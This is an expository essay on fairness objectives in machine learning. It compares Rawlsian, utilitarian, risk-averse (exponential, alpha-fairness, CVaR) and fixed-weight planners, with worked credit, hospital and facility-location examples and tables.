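Rigobon presents his objective as a relaxation of Rawls's veil of ignorance. As he acknowledges, it leaves out the liberties and opportunities that Rawls put first. It also simplifies the veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Rawls's "thick" veil with the "thin" one in Harsanyi's theory. Behind a thin veil, the chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires but not which person she is. Rawls wanted the parties to know nothing about their particular society either, so that they could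 judge its institutions without taking them for granted.

Rigobon's planner is behind a thin veil, since she can see every loss in the data. If past discrimination has left one group with lower incomes and poor credit records, she takes that as given and asks only how to distribute the model's losses. Applicants whom the bank refused in the past also have no repayment outcome, so unless the bank can estimate their losses some other way, her lottery leaves them out and she has no reason to consider how the model would serve them.

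Using risk aversion also departs from Rawls. Critics often say that Rawls's parties would follow maximin only if they were risk-averse, and Rigobon in effect accepts this by treating the Rawlsian objective as the limit of high risk aversion. Rawls denied that the parties have this disposition. He argued that their situation makes it rational to choose cautiously, much as people who enjoy gambling still insure their homes. The parties choose once, they can never renegotiate, and the choice determines all their prospects.

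According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought maximin rational under three conditions:

- there is little or no basis for estimating probabilities;
- the chooser can live with the outcome that maximin guarantees and cares relatively little about gaining more;
- the alternatives could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role. That helps Rigobon, whose planner knows the probabilities exactly, because equal odds then do not by themselves rule out extreme caution. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on what the algorithm decides. A bank retrains its credit model regularly, and a refused applicant can often try another bank, so Rawls's reasons for caution are fairly weak for lending. They are stronger for an algorithm that helps decide who stays in jail before trial.

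Harsanyi, from the opposite side, could object that a planner who measures losses in his utilities and then applies a positive λ counts risk aversion twice, because those utilities already reflect how people feel about risk. She would have to answer that she cares about how harm is spread between people, as well as the risks each would accept for themselves.

### What the planner has to supply

The formula uses only each person's loss and a value of λ, with no group labels, and c does not change if two people exchange losses. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* treats this anonymity as the usual requirement of impartiality and notes that without it, a planner's attitude to risk could conceal a preference about who benefits. A planner who uses unequal group weights makes such a preference explicit.

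The weights therefore depend heavily on the choice of loss. Suppose two borrowers both repaid, and the model had given one an 80 per cent chance of doing so and the other 40 per cent. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, so with λ = 5 the second borrower has about five times the weight of the first. Another common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. By that measure their losses are 0.22 and 0.92, and the second borrower has 32 times the weight. Neither measure was designed to measure harm, and although both give the second borrower the larger loss, they differ in how much larger, and the exponential magnifies that difference.

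The planner could also reintroduce group weights through the measure of loss, for instance by doubling one group's losses before applying the formula. Rigobon rules this out by requiring the same measure for everyone. But the same decision can harm some people more than others. If a refusal does more damage to an applicant with no savings, a common measure has to take savings into account, and somebody has to decide by how much.

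The requirement is easier to meet when the harm has a natural measure. Economists who study inequality already use the same formula, which they call the Kolm–Pollak equally-distributed equivalent. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the distances that residents must travel to a supermarket or polling place. The result is the distance that, if everyone had to travel it, would be as bad as the unequal distances they actually face. Suppose four residents travel an average of 100 units. If each travels 100, the score is 100. If three travel 0 and the fourth travels 400, the score is 142.9 at a moderate level of inequality aversion and 190.9 at twice that level.

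Horton and colleagues prefer this formula to the maximum partly because of the *principle of transfers*, under which a measure should improve when some of the burden moves from a worse-off person to a better-off one. The maximum distance doesn't change after such a move unless the move involves whoever travels furthest. They also show how to find the best sites in very large problems. Taking a logarithm doesn't change which option has the lowest score, so the planner can minimise the plain sum of exponentials and calculate the exponential of each distance in advance. In their tests on large American cities, the chosen sites considerably shortened the journeys of the worst-off residents and kept the average close to its minimum. Before the 2024 presidential election, advocacy groups used the model to look for early-voting sites in a Georgia county.

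Distance is still only a rough measure of harm, since two kilometres is harder to travel without a car. But every resident would prefer a shorter journey, whereas a borrower who is going to default may well prefer a model that wrongly predicts repayment.

### Tilted risk, the same objective in machine learning

The objective was already known in machine learning. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) studies the same formula, with a parameter t, called the *tilt*, in place of λ. A later paper by Li and colleagues traces the formula to finance, which has long had a version called entropic risk, and to optimisation work from the 1970s that uses exponentials as a smooth substitute for the maximum. Li and colleagues also derive the same limits and weights, so the main novelty in Rigobon's paper is the moral argument from the veil of ignorance.

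Li and colleagues also allow t to be negative, which gives badly served people less weight than others. A negative t can be useful when large losses come from corrupted records, but behind the veil it would describe a chooser who prefers risk.

They prove that, between the two limits, the fitted models' average loss never falls and their maximum loss never rises as t increases from zero. The proof covers generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression but not neural networks. It establishes the direction of the trade-off but not its size, which depends on the data.

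In one experiment, Li and colleagues compressed each credit-card customer's record into a few numbers. A standard compression method may discard more detail for one group than for another. They applied the tilt to the average losses of customers with more and less education. With t = 200, the two losses were almost identical, as under a minimax objective. With t = 10, the gap narrowed less, and the better-served group's loss rose less.

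Another experiment used a dataset with one rare case for every twenty common ones. Ordinary training classified 50 per cent of the rare cases correctly and 89 per cent of all cases. When Li and colleagues applied a tilt of 50 to the two classes, these figures rose to 84 and 92 per cent. They measured accuracy on cases left out of training, so the improvement was not just a closer fit to the training records. However, both experiments apply the tilt to groups, so they need group labels, which Rigobon's individual version does not require.

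The extra computation is modest. In all the case studies in their longer paper, Li and colleagues could train a tilted model in two to three times the time needed for an ordinary one.

### The trade-off in five datasets

Rigobon fitted models to five datasets to see how much a planner must raise the average loss to lower the maximum loss. There was a clear trade-off on two of them, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and Communities and Crime, which covers crime rates in American communities. On these two, a planner has to decide how much extra average loss to accept. On a third, Credit Card Default, there was almost no trade-off, so a utilitarian and a Rawlsian could accept nearly the same model.

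The maximum in these comparisons is the largest prediction error, which may not be the greatest harm. A defendant who reoffends after the model rates him as low-risk has a large loss, though the rating could only have helped him. In Communities and Crime, each record describes a whole community, so a planner behind the veil imagines being a community instead of a person, and the objective does not account for how individual residents fare.

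Rigobon also found that deeper neural networks reduced the maximum loss. A more flexible model can fit unusual people without fitting everyone else worse, so the planner may do better by improving the model than by moving along a simple model's trade-off. A model that reduced every loss to zero would be the best choice for every λ.

But Rigobon measured these losses on the same records that he used for training. A large network can partly memorise its training data, including the repayment history of an unusual borrower, and then do badly on the next borrower like her. The maximum loss is especially hard to carry over to new people, because it depends on a single record and the next applicant may have a larger loss than anyone in the sample. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between training losses and losses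 in the wider population, but only for negative tilt, so its guarantees do not cover a planner who gives more weight to the people served worst.

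## Risk aversion over groups, and other ways to measure it

Rigobon's objective gives a model the same score whether the people it serves badly are scattered across the population or all belong to one group. A planner who cares about the difference can apply her risk aversion to the groups' average utilities instead of to individual losses. She then has to specify the groups, as a planner with fixed weights does, but the groups' weights still depend on how the algorithm treats them.

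### Drawing the group first

Liang and Lu derive this objective from a lottery with two stages. Behind the veil of ignorance, the chooser first finds out which group she belongs to, and then which of its members she is. If she dislikes risk in the first stage but not in the second, she maximises

Σ p_g · φ(U_g),

where p_g is group g's share of the population, U_g is its average utility and φ is an increasing, concave function such as the square root.

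If a policy raises U_g by a small amount δ, the objective rises by p_g · φ′(U_g) · δ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. With fixed weights, the same change would add ψ_g · p_g · δ to welfare, so φ′(U_g) acts as the group's weight in place of ψ_g. The slope of the square root is 1/(2√U), which gives a group with an average utility of 0.2 twice the weight of a group at 0.8. If the two groups swapped average utilities, their weights would also swap.

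This planner can object to the classifier that accepts every Black man and white woman and refuses everyone else. If φ is the square root and the planner uses four equal groups defined by race and sex, the classifier scores 0.5, while a policy that accepts half of each group scores √0.5 ≈ 0.71. If the planner uses only the two races, both policies score 0.71. Because φ is concave, dividing the groups more finely can lower a policy's score but never raise it. A firm that wanted its algorithm to score well would therefore ask for broad groups.

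### The conflict with parity

In the hospital example from the background section, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other need treatment. The welfare planner treats only the needier group, which gives both groups an average utility of 0.8. With the square root, welfare is √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

If the hospital must treat the same share q of each group, as equalised odds requires, the needier group's average is 0.2 + 0.6q and the other's is 0.8 − 0.6q. These add up to 1, so a planner who dislikes inequality between the groups sets q = 0.5 to make them equal, which gives welfare of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Relaxing the constraint hardly helps, because among patients who need treatment, the welfare planner treats everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Even a constraint that allowed a gap of 99 percentage points between these treatment rates would rule out her policy.

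Liang and Lu observe that the planner loses more from the constraint the more she cares about fairness. This is true of rules that leave the groups unequal. Treating everybody gives the groups averages of 0.8 and 0.2. A risk-neutral chooser values this as much as a certain 0.5, a chooser who uses the square root as much as a certain 0.45, and one who uses −1/u as much as a certain 0.32. But the best rule under equalised odds gives both groups 0.5, which every chooser values at 0.5.

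They prove in Proposition 1 that for any parity designer and any welfare designer, there is some population on which the two disagree. The parity designer can require statistical parity, equalised odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, combined with any measure of accuracy. The welfare designer can use any increasing, concave φ and any utility function under which different decisions are best for different people. The proof constructs a population much like the hospital's. The result also holds when φ is not concave, so risk aversion does not cause the disagreement.

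The proposition does not establish how common such populations are or how much welfare is at stake in a typical one. It also does not show that parity constraints are mistaken. Liang and Lu conclude only that anyone who defends these constraints needs a reason other than this kind of choice behind the veil.

They also show that both designers can be described as maximising an increasing function of average accuracy or utility, minus a penalty for unfairness. The parity designer's penalty is infinite for any violation. The welfare designer's penalty is

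φ(Σ p_g · U_g) − Σ p_g · φ(U_g),

which is zero when the groups have equal averages and grows as they move apart. If the hospital treats everybody, it comes to √0.5 − 0.671 ≈ 0.036. The welfare designer will accept some inequality if the overall average rises enough, and the parity designer will not accept a violation for any gain.

### How the weights respond to outcomes

The choice of φ determines how quickly a group gains weight as it falls behind. Four objectives are in common use.

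- The *exponential* objective is Rigobon's formula applied to groups, (1/λ) log Σ p·exp(λL). The ratio of two groups' weights depends on the difference between their losses.
- The *power* objective, or *alpha-fairness*, maximises Σ p·U^(1−α)/(1−α), or Σ p·log U when α = 1. The weight is proportional to 1/U^α, so the ratio of two weights depends on the ratio of the utilities. The square root corresponds to α = 0.5.
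- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss of the worst-served fraction k of the population. Everyone in that fraction has the same weight and everyone else has none.
- The minimax objective puts all the weight on the worst-served group.

The table applies them to four groups of equal size with average utilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and takes each group's loss to be 1 − U. The planner would consider it just as good for every group to have the utility in the third column as for the groups to have their actual utilities. The last two columns show what happens to the worst-served group's share of the weight if every group gains 1 unit of utility, or if every group's utility doubles.

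| Objective | Share of weight, best-served to worst-served group | Equally good common utility | Worst group's share, all gain 1 | Worst group's share, all double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 12%, 19%, 28%, 41% | 0.45 | 41% | 57% |
| Power, α = 1 | 12%, 16%, 24%, 48% | 0.44 | 31% | 48% |
| CVaR, k = ½ | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
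| Minimax | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

The exponential and power objectives produce similar weights here only because of the scale on which utility is measured. If a planner halves the unit of utility, every number doubles, and under the exponential objective she must halve λ to keep making the same decisions. Under the power objective, changing the unit doesn't affect her decisions, but moving the zero point can. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* cites a theorem that, under a few standard conditions, the power family contains the only welfare functions whose rankings stay the same when everyone's benefit is multiplied by the same number.

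The zero point matters because alpha-fairness requires every utility to be positive. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if some are not. In the table, adding 1 cuts the worst-served group's share from 48 to 31 per cent, so whoever picks the constant is also choosing how much inequality matters. The power objective suits quantities with a natural zero, such as income or years of life. The exponential objective is safer for quantities where only differences are meaningful.

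CVaR avoids both problems, but here it depends only on the average of the worst-served half. If the planner moves 0.1 from the group at 0.4 to the group at 0.2, both end up at 0.3 and the score does not change, although every other objective in the table except the utilitarian one improves. She could also cut the second group from 0.6 to 0.4 without changing the score, because the worst-served half would still average 0.3.

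### When alpha-fairness leads to parity

Liang and Lu's result leaves open the possibility that a welfare planner and a parity designer agree on a particular population. Chen and colleagues work out when this happens under alpha-fairness, which they apply to individuals. An applicant has a baseline utility b if refused and a + b if selected. Selecting that applicant therefore adds

[(a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)] / (1−α)

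to welfare, or log(a + b) − log b when α = 1, and the planner fills her places in order of this number. A low baseline moves an applicant up the order, and does so more strongly the larger α is.

In their first scenario, members of the advantaged group gain between 0.5 and 1.5 units from being selected, and members of a protected group gain between 0.2 and 1, with gains spread evenly over each range. The protected group also has the lower baseline. If there is room for 60 per cent of all applicants, the planner selects the same proportion of each group when α = 0.833.

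We can see why from the last person selected from each group under parity. The advantaged applicant gains 0.9 and the protected applicant 0.52. Suppose their baselines are 1 and 0.5. A utilitarian would give the place to the advantaged applicant. At α = 1 the planner compares log(1.9/1) = 0.64 with log(1.02/0.5) = 0.71 and prefers the protected applicant. With these baselines the planner is indifferent at an α of about 0.84, close to the value that Chen and colleagues report.

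They point out that α = 1 (*proportional fairness*) is the most widely defended version of alpha-fairness, and that it often favours selecting a larger share of the protected group than of the other, in which case equal selection rates give the protected group too little. The conclusion reverses if selection can do harm. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the protected group, as when borrowers default and are evicted. As the overall selection rate approaches two-thirds, the α needed to justify parity grows without limit, and above two-thirds no value of α justifies it.

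Equal opportunity usually requires a smaller α. Suppose 65 per cent of the advantaged group and 50 per cent of the protected group are qualified (60 per cent overall), and there are places for 25 per cent. Selecting the same share of qualified people from each group then means selecting about 27 per cent of the advantaged group and 21 per cent of the protected group. If there are exactly as many places as qualified applicants, equal opportunity requires selecting all of them and nobody else, whatever their baselines. Chen and colleagues consider the criterion unsuitable in that case because it reflects only accuracy. They are equally doubtful about predictive parity, which is satisfied almost automatically when places are scarce because almost everyone selected is qualified.

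None of this contradicts Proposition 1. The α that produces parity rises with the share of applicants selected, so a planner who keeps α at 0.833 will not keep selecting equal shares if the number of places changes. The exact values also depend on simplifying assumptions, such as a single baseline for everyone in a group.

### Risk measures from finance

The table could include many more objectives. One way to narrow the choice is to list the properties a good objective should have. Williamson and Menon (*Fairness Risk Measures*, 2019) borrow such a list from finance, where a *risk measure* turns an uncertain loss into a single number. They treat the average loss of a randomly drawn group as the uncertain loss and propose seven axioms.

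One is *monotonicity*, meaning that the score cannot improve when every group's loss stays the same or rises. This excludes some natural-looking rules, such as minimising the average loss plus twice the standard deviation between groups. With two equal groups, losses of 0 and 0.4 score 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, while losses of 0.4 and 0.4 score only 0.4. A planner using this rule would therefore harm the better-served group just to close the gap.

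Another axiom is *convexity*. Williamson and Menon argue that without it, a planner could improve the score by dividing people into more subgroups. Together with monotonicity, convexity also keeps training convex, and therefore tractable, whenever the underlying problem is convex. A further axiom, *aversity*, requires any inequality between groups to make the score worse than the plain average.

Two of the axioms require that adding the same loss to every group adds that amount to the score, and that doubling every loss doubles the score. The exponential objective fails the second. In the example above, its score for the losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.55, but doubling the losses raises it to 1.18 rather than 1.10. The power objective's equally good common utility fails the first. CVaR satisfies all seven axioms, which is why Williamson and Menon concentrate on it, though they do not claim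 that measures outside their list are illegitimate. The case against the exponential is weak, since a planner may reasonably become more cautious when the stakes double.

To train a model with CVaR, they minimise

ρ + (1/k) Σ p_g · max(L_g − ρ, 0)

over the model and a threshold ρ together. Groups with losses below the threshold drop out. In the four-group example with k = ½, setting ρ = 0.6 gives 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.7, the average of the two largest losses.

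Williamson and Menon tested the method on artificial data and on the Adult census records, with men and women as the groups. Over 100 random splits of the data, reducing k narrowed the gap between the groups' losses and raised their average. They measured the loss used for training rather than the share of people classified wrongly, so the result does not establish that error rates would converge in the same way. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers with several classes, penalising losses above the average or beyond a chosen quantile.

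If the planner does not know people's groups, she can apply a risk measure to individual losses, as Rigobon does. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, notes that limiting the largest individual losses can make performance more consistent even without group labels.

### Fixed weights and risk aversion together

A planner can combine ψ with risk aversion by maximising Σ ψ_g · p_g · φ(U_g), which gives group g an effective weight of ψ_g · φ′(U_g). Suppose she gives one group a ψ of 1.5 because of past injustice, gives the other group 1, and uses the square root for φ. If the groups are equally well off, the first has 1.5 times the weight of the second. If the first group's average utility is 0.9 and the second's is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 × √(0.4/0.9) = 1. If the first group's average then rises while the second's stays the same, the second group has the larger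 weight. This partly answers the objection that fixed weights do not respond to results, and it still allows her to treat two groups differently when their present circumstances are the same.

Williamson and Menon allow something similar with CVaR. The planner replaces the population shares with reference weights of her own, for example 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for another. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes CVaR as the worst expected loss when an adversary may multiply each group's reference weight by at most 1/k. Suppose k = ½ and the planner gives the worst-served of the four groups a reference weight of 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. The adversary then puts 80 per cent on the worst-served group, whose loss is 0.8, and the remaining 20 per cent on the next worst, whose loss is 0.6. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, compared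 with 0.70 under equal reference weights. As k shrinks, the cap loosens, and at the minimax limit the reference weights no longer matter as long as none is zero.

On this view, fixed weights and risk aversion differ in how many sets of weights the planner considers. She considers only one when the weights are fixed, whereas under minimax she considers all of them and judges each model by the least favourable. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) similarly proves that a suitable set of weight vectors can generate any inequality measure in a broad convex class. Someone still has to choose the set, as in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), where an auditor decides how important each group is before applying CVaR to the results. The resulting test is more lenient than one that covers every group, however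 rare.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, combines fixed weights with a different kind of risk. His planner knows the weights but not how a policy will turn out. Whitmeyer requires that her valuation depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, that it never fall when prospects improve for every group, and that unrelated risks not affect her ranking. He proves that she must then value an uncertain policy X by averaging terms of the form

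−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ · q·X)]

over various sets of weights q and degrees of risk aversion λ, where E stands for the expected value. (The full result also allows for a taste for risk.) The average of the sets q must equal ψ, the weights she uses when nothing is uncertain.

Suppose two groups have equal weight. One policy gives each of them 0.5, and another tosses a coin to decide which group gets 1 and which gets 0. A planner who adds up the groups first sees a weighted total of 0.5 either way and is indifferent. A planner who values each group's gamble separately, with λ = 2, values each at only 0.28 and prefers the certain policy. The two planners would agree on every choice that involves no risk, so we cannot tell from ψ how a planner will choose between uncertain policies.

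Neither, however, penalizes inequality as such. Both assign the same value to a policy that is certain to give one group 1 and the other 0 as to one that gives each 0.5, whereas a risk-averse chooser behind the veil would prefer the second. Risk aversion in Whitmeyer's sense protects groups from uncertain policies. A planner who also wants to protect them from predictably unequal policies has to choose ψ accordingly or add a concave φ.

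### Welfare objectives in training

In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) distinguish two ways to put a welfare function into a learning system. The designer can train an ordinary predictor and then maximise welfare when making decisions, as in Rambachan and colleagues' model, or can include welfare in the training itself.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* uses welfare as a constraint. The model minimises prediction loss while keeping the average of b^(1−α) above a minimum level τ, with α between 0 and 1. A person's benefit, b, rises when the prediction is more favourable than the truth. For the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues set b at 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one and 1.5 for an undeserved favourable one. They work with individuals but say the method extends readily to groups.

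They use an example of five people to explain why they constrain welfare rather than inequality. One model gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A planner who looks only at equality prefers the first, and so does a Rawlsian. If welfare is the average square root of the benefits, the second model scores 0.996 and the first 0.894, because four people gain at least 0.1 and the fifth loses only 0.02.

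Raising τ reduced inequality between individuals on both the COMPAS and the Communities and Crime data, with some loss of accuracy. It also narrowed the racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates. On COMPAS, the model at first counted being male against a defendant, but counted it in his favour once τ was high enough. Much of the effect came from making predictions more favourable for everyone, and the false negative gap closed completely only when everybody received a prediction at least as good as the truth. A bank with a limited number of loans could not treat every applicant this favourably. A high τ also did not keep the groups' average predictions close together on the crime data, because making every prediction more favourable by the same amount leaves the difference between groups unchanged.

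Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use alpha-fairness for the decision and train the predictor to support it. In *decision-focused learning*, a model learns from the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to, rather than their accuracy. Wang and Chen measure that quality by *regret*, the welfare lost when the planner relies on predictions instead of the true benefits. Some versions also reward accuracy or penalise unequal errors between groups. They tested the method on records of 48,784 patients, 11.4 per cent of them Black, dividing a budget among 5,000 patients at a time.

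| Predictor (α = 2) | Regret, trained for accuracy only | Regret, best decision-focused method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.193 | 0.130 | 32.6% |
| Small neural network | 0.155 | 0.129 | 16.8% |
| Larger neural network | 0.139 | 0.129 | 7.2% |

The advantage shrinks as the predictor improves, which fits Rambachan and colleagues' argument that a planner with good predictions can wait until the decision stage to apply her values. With the larger network, the advantage disappeared when α was 0.5 or 1.5. Training on regret alone also more than tripled the disparity in prediction error between Black and other patients, from 21.2 to 71.0. Adding a penalty for the disparity brought it down to 27.2 without increasing regret.

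Wang and Chen apply the power function twice, first within each group and then across groups. They note that at α = 1 and α = 2 this gives the same result as applying it once to individuals, so the grouping does not affect the gains in the table, where α is 2. At other positive values of α, the formula contains a group weight that nobody chose, because it adds up utilities within a group instead of averaging them. If Black patients and the rest had identical distributions of utility, then at α = 0.5 or 1.5 a Black patient would have √(88.6/11.4) ≈ 2.8 times the weight of another patient with the same utility, because the group is smaller. Liang and Lu's version, which uses averages and population shares, would give these two patients equal weight.

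Developers of language models face a similar choice when groups prefer different answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward, and the developer has to combine the groups' rewards into one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares using the lowest group reward, the average, the highest, and an adaptive rule called Alpha. On an index where 1 means that all groups receive identical rewards, the adaptive rule often reached 0.99. A model that served every group equally badly would also score 1, but the adaptive rule served the worst-off group better than averaging did and kept the average score competitive.

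A welfare function can also guide whose opinions to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses one to divide a limited amount of human feedback between types of user, and leaves AI to label the rest. Welfare here means the quality of the training data for each type of user. Equalising that quality may still produce a model that serves some types worse, so the study tests the trained models separately.

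## One problem solved both ways

Fixed weights and risk aversion are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a bank has to use one model for two groups, a majority with 80 per cent of its customers and a minority with 20 per cent. The model has a single setting, θ. Each majority customer has a loss of θ² and each minority customer has a loss of (1 − θ)², so the majority's loss is zero at θ = 0 and the minority's is zero at θ = 1.

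### Solving for θ

A planner who fixes the weights in advance gives the minority as a whole a weight of v and the majority 1 − v. She minimises

(1 − v)·θ² + v·(1 − θ)² = (θ − v)² + v(1 − v).

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so the best θ is v. A utilitarian counts every customer equally, so v = 0.2 and θ = 0.2. A minimax planner sets θ to 0.5, where the two losses are equal. If each majority customer counts as 1 and each minority customer as ψ, then v = 0.2ψ/(0.8 + 0.2ψ), and ψ = 4 gives the minimax result.

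A risk-averse designer uses the exponential weights derived earlier. The ratio of the minority's total weight to the majority's is then (0.2/0.8) × exp(λ × the difference between their losses), and that difference is (1 − θ)² − θ² = 1 − 2θ. At her best setting θ again equals the minority's total weight, so the ratio must also be θ/(1 − θ). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

ln 4 + ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = λ(1 − 2θ).

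| θ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | ψ that gives this θ | λ that gives this θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1 | approaching 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.67 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | growing without limit |

The first step away from the utilitarian setting cuts the minority's loss by 0.15 and raises the average loss by only 0.01, whereas the step from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the minority's loss by 0.11 and raises the average loss by 0.05. The designer needs a λ of nearly 12 to reach 0.45, and no finite λ is enough to reach 0.5.

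These figures use Rigobon's objective for individuals. He also gives a version for groups, which averages over the groups regardless of size. In this problem it sets θ to 0.5 for every λ, because the two groups start with equal weight and have equal losses when θ is 0.5. Even a designer with almost no risk aversion would then count each minority customer four times as much as a majority customer.

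### The fixed weights behind a risk-averse choice

Every λ in the table has a matching ψ because of the shape of the frontier. If we plot each setting as a point, with the majority's loss on one axis and the minority's on the other, the points form a *convex* frontier, a curve that bows towards the origin. At any point on this curve we can draw a *supporting line*, a straight line that touches the curve there and has the rest of the curve on the far side from the origin.

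All the points on a line of this kind have the same weighted total loss for some pair of weights, and every point beyond it has a higher total. For θ = 0.3, the line is

0.7 × majority's loss + 0.3 × minority's loss = 0.21.

Any other setting gives a total of 0.21 + (θ − 0.3)², so a planner with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 cannot do better. Fallah and colleagues picture a planner with fixed weights sliding such a line outwards from the origin until it first touches the frontier.

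A risk-averse designer always chooses a model on the frontier, because her score improves whenever one group's loss falls and the other's doesn't rise. If the frontier is convex, there is a supporting line at her choice, so some fixed weights would have led to the same model. This argument holds for any objective that gets worse when either group's loss rises, not just the exponential one, and it extends to any number of groups.

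But the designer can't use those weights as a shortcut, because they depend on the losses at the solution. Suppose she has λ = 1.35 and starts from the utilitarian weight of 0.2 on the minority. The resulting losses imply a weight of 0.36. If she retrains with 0.36, the new losses imply 0.27, and further rounds give 0.32, then 0.29, approaching 0.3. Rigobon finds the same circularity in a regression with one characteristic. His solution looks like an ordinary least-squares estimate with extra weight on the badly served, but the weights depend on the estimate, so no formula gives the estimate directly.

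The match between λ and ψ also depends on everyone in a group having the same loss. When losses vary within groups, fixed weights can still match the choice of a designer who is averse to individual risk if the frontier of individual losses is convex, but these are weights on people. Group weights may not be able to reproduce her choice. In Rigobon's experiment with the COMPAS records, raising λ brought the racial groups closer together but also increased both the average and the largest group loss. He suggests that equality may make all groups worse off.

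### When equality makes both groups worse off

Some people would accept that result. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31 per cent of subjects were willing to choose a more equal division that left everybody with less. Their paper allows for such preferences by defining a wider *fairness-accuracy frontier*. One pair of group errors dominates another if neither group's error nor the gap between them is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The frontier contains every achievable pair that no other pair dominates. It therefore accommodates utilitarians, Rawlsians, planners with any positive group weights, and egalitarians who care about the gap first.

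They prove that this frontier can take two shapes. If the inputs are *group-balanced*, meaning that each group does better than the other under its own best algorithm, the frontier is the ordinary one, and it never includes a policy that harms both groups to narrow the gap. The bank's inputs are group-balanced. Otherwise the inputs are *group-skewed*, and the frontier may have an extra stretch along which both groups' errors rise as the gap closes.

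We can make the bank's problem group-skewed by adding a loss of 1.2 to every minority customer, whatever the model. At θ = 1, which minimises the minority's loss, the majority loses 1 and the minority loses 1.2. Their losses are equal only at θ = 1.1, where both groups lose 1.21. No positive weights and no λ would justify this choice, so egalitarians disagree with everyone else here. In Fallah and colleagues' linear model, the skewed case arises only if one group's unavoidable loss exceeds the other's by more than a threshold, which is 1 in this example.

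If the bank could use group membership, it would choose θ = 0 for the majority and θ = 1 for the minority, with losses of 0 and 1.2. Liang and colleagues show that when the algorithm takes group membership as an input, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error at every point on the frontier. The only remaining choice is whether to harm the better-off group for the sake of equality.

### The same values in new circumstances

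A planner with a fixed v of 0.4 and a risk-averse planner with λ = 4.9 both set θ to 0.4, so an observer can't tell them apart until the problem changes. Suppose the minority's needs move closer to the majority's, so that the minority's loss becomes (0.6 − θ)². The planner with fixed weights keeps a weight of 0.4 on the minority and lowers θ to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The smaller losses reduce the risk-averse planner's implied weight on the minority to 0.32, so she lowers θ to about 0.19. The table also shows what happens if the minority's needs move further away.

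| Setting that suits the minority | Planner | Minority's total weight | θ | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Fixed weights | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.058 | 0.130 |
| 0.6 | λ = 4.9 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.166 |
| 1.0 | Either | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 1.4 | Fixed weights | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.314 | 0.706 |
| 1.4 | λ = 4.9 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.380 | 0.614 |

Risk aversion protects the minority more when the groups' needs diverge and less when they converge, so in the first case the minority does worse than it would under fixed weights. A planner who chose a weight of 0.4 to make up for a past injustice would want to keep it fixed.

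Part of the difference arises because the exponential is sensitive to the scale of the losses. Moving the minority's best setting from 1 to 0.6 multiplies the losses at any weight by 0.36, which has the same effect as cutting λ from 4.9 to about 1.8. If the planner had started with a weight of 0.4 on the minority and minimised the average of some power of the losses instead, she would have kept that weight in every row of the table.

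The two planners also respond differently to harm that the model can't prevent. Suppose the minority's best setting is 1 again, but each of its members suffers an extra loss of 0.5 whatever the bank does. With fixed weights, θ stays at 0.4, because the extra loss is the same under every model. With λ = 4.9, θ rises to about 0.58. The majority's loss goes up from 0.16 to 0.33, and the part of the minority's loss that depends on the model falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The risk-averse planner is using the credit model to compensate the minority for a loss that the model doesn't affect. She may well want to do that if the 0.5 is real hardship, but she would hardly want to if it only reflects that the minority's repayments are harder to predict.

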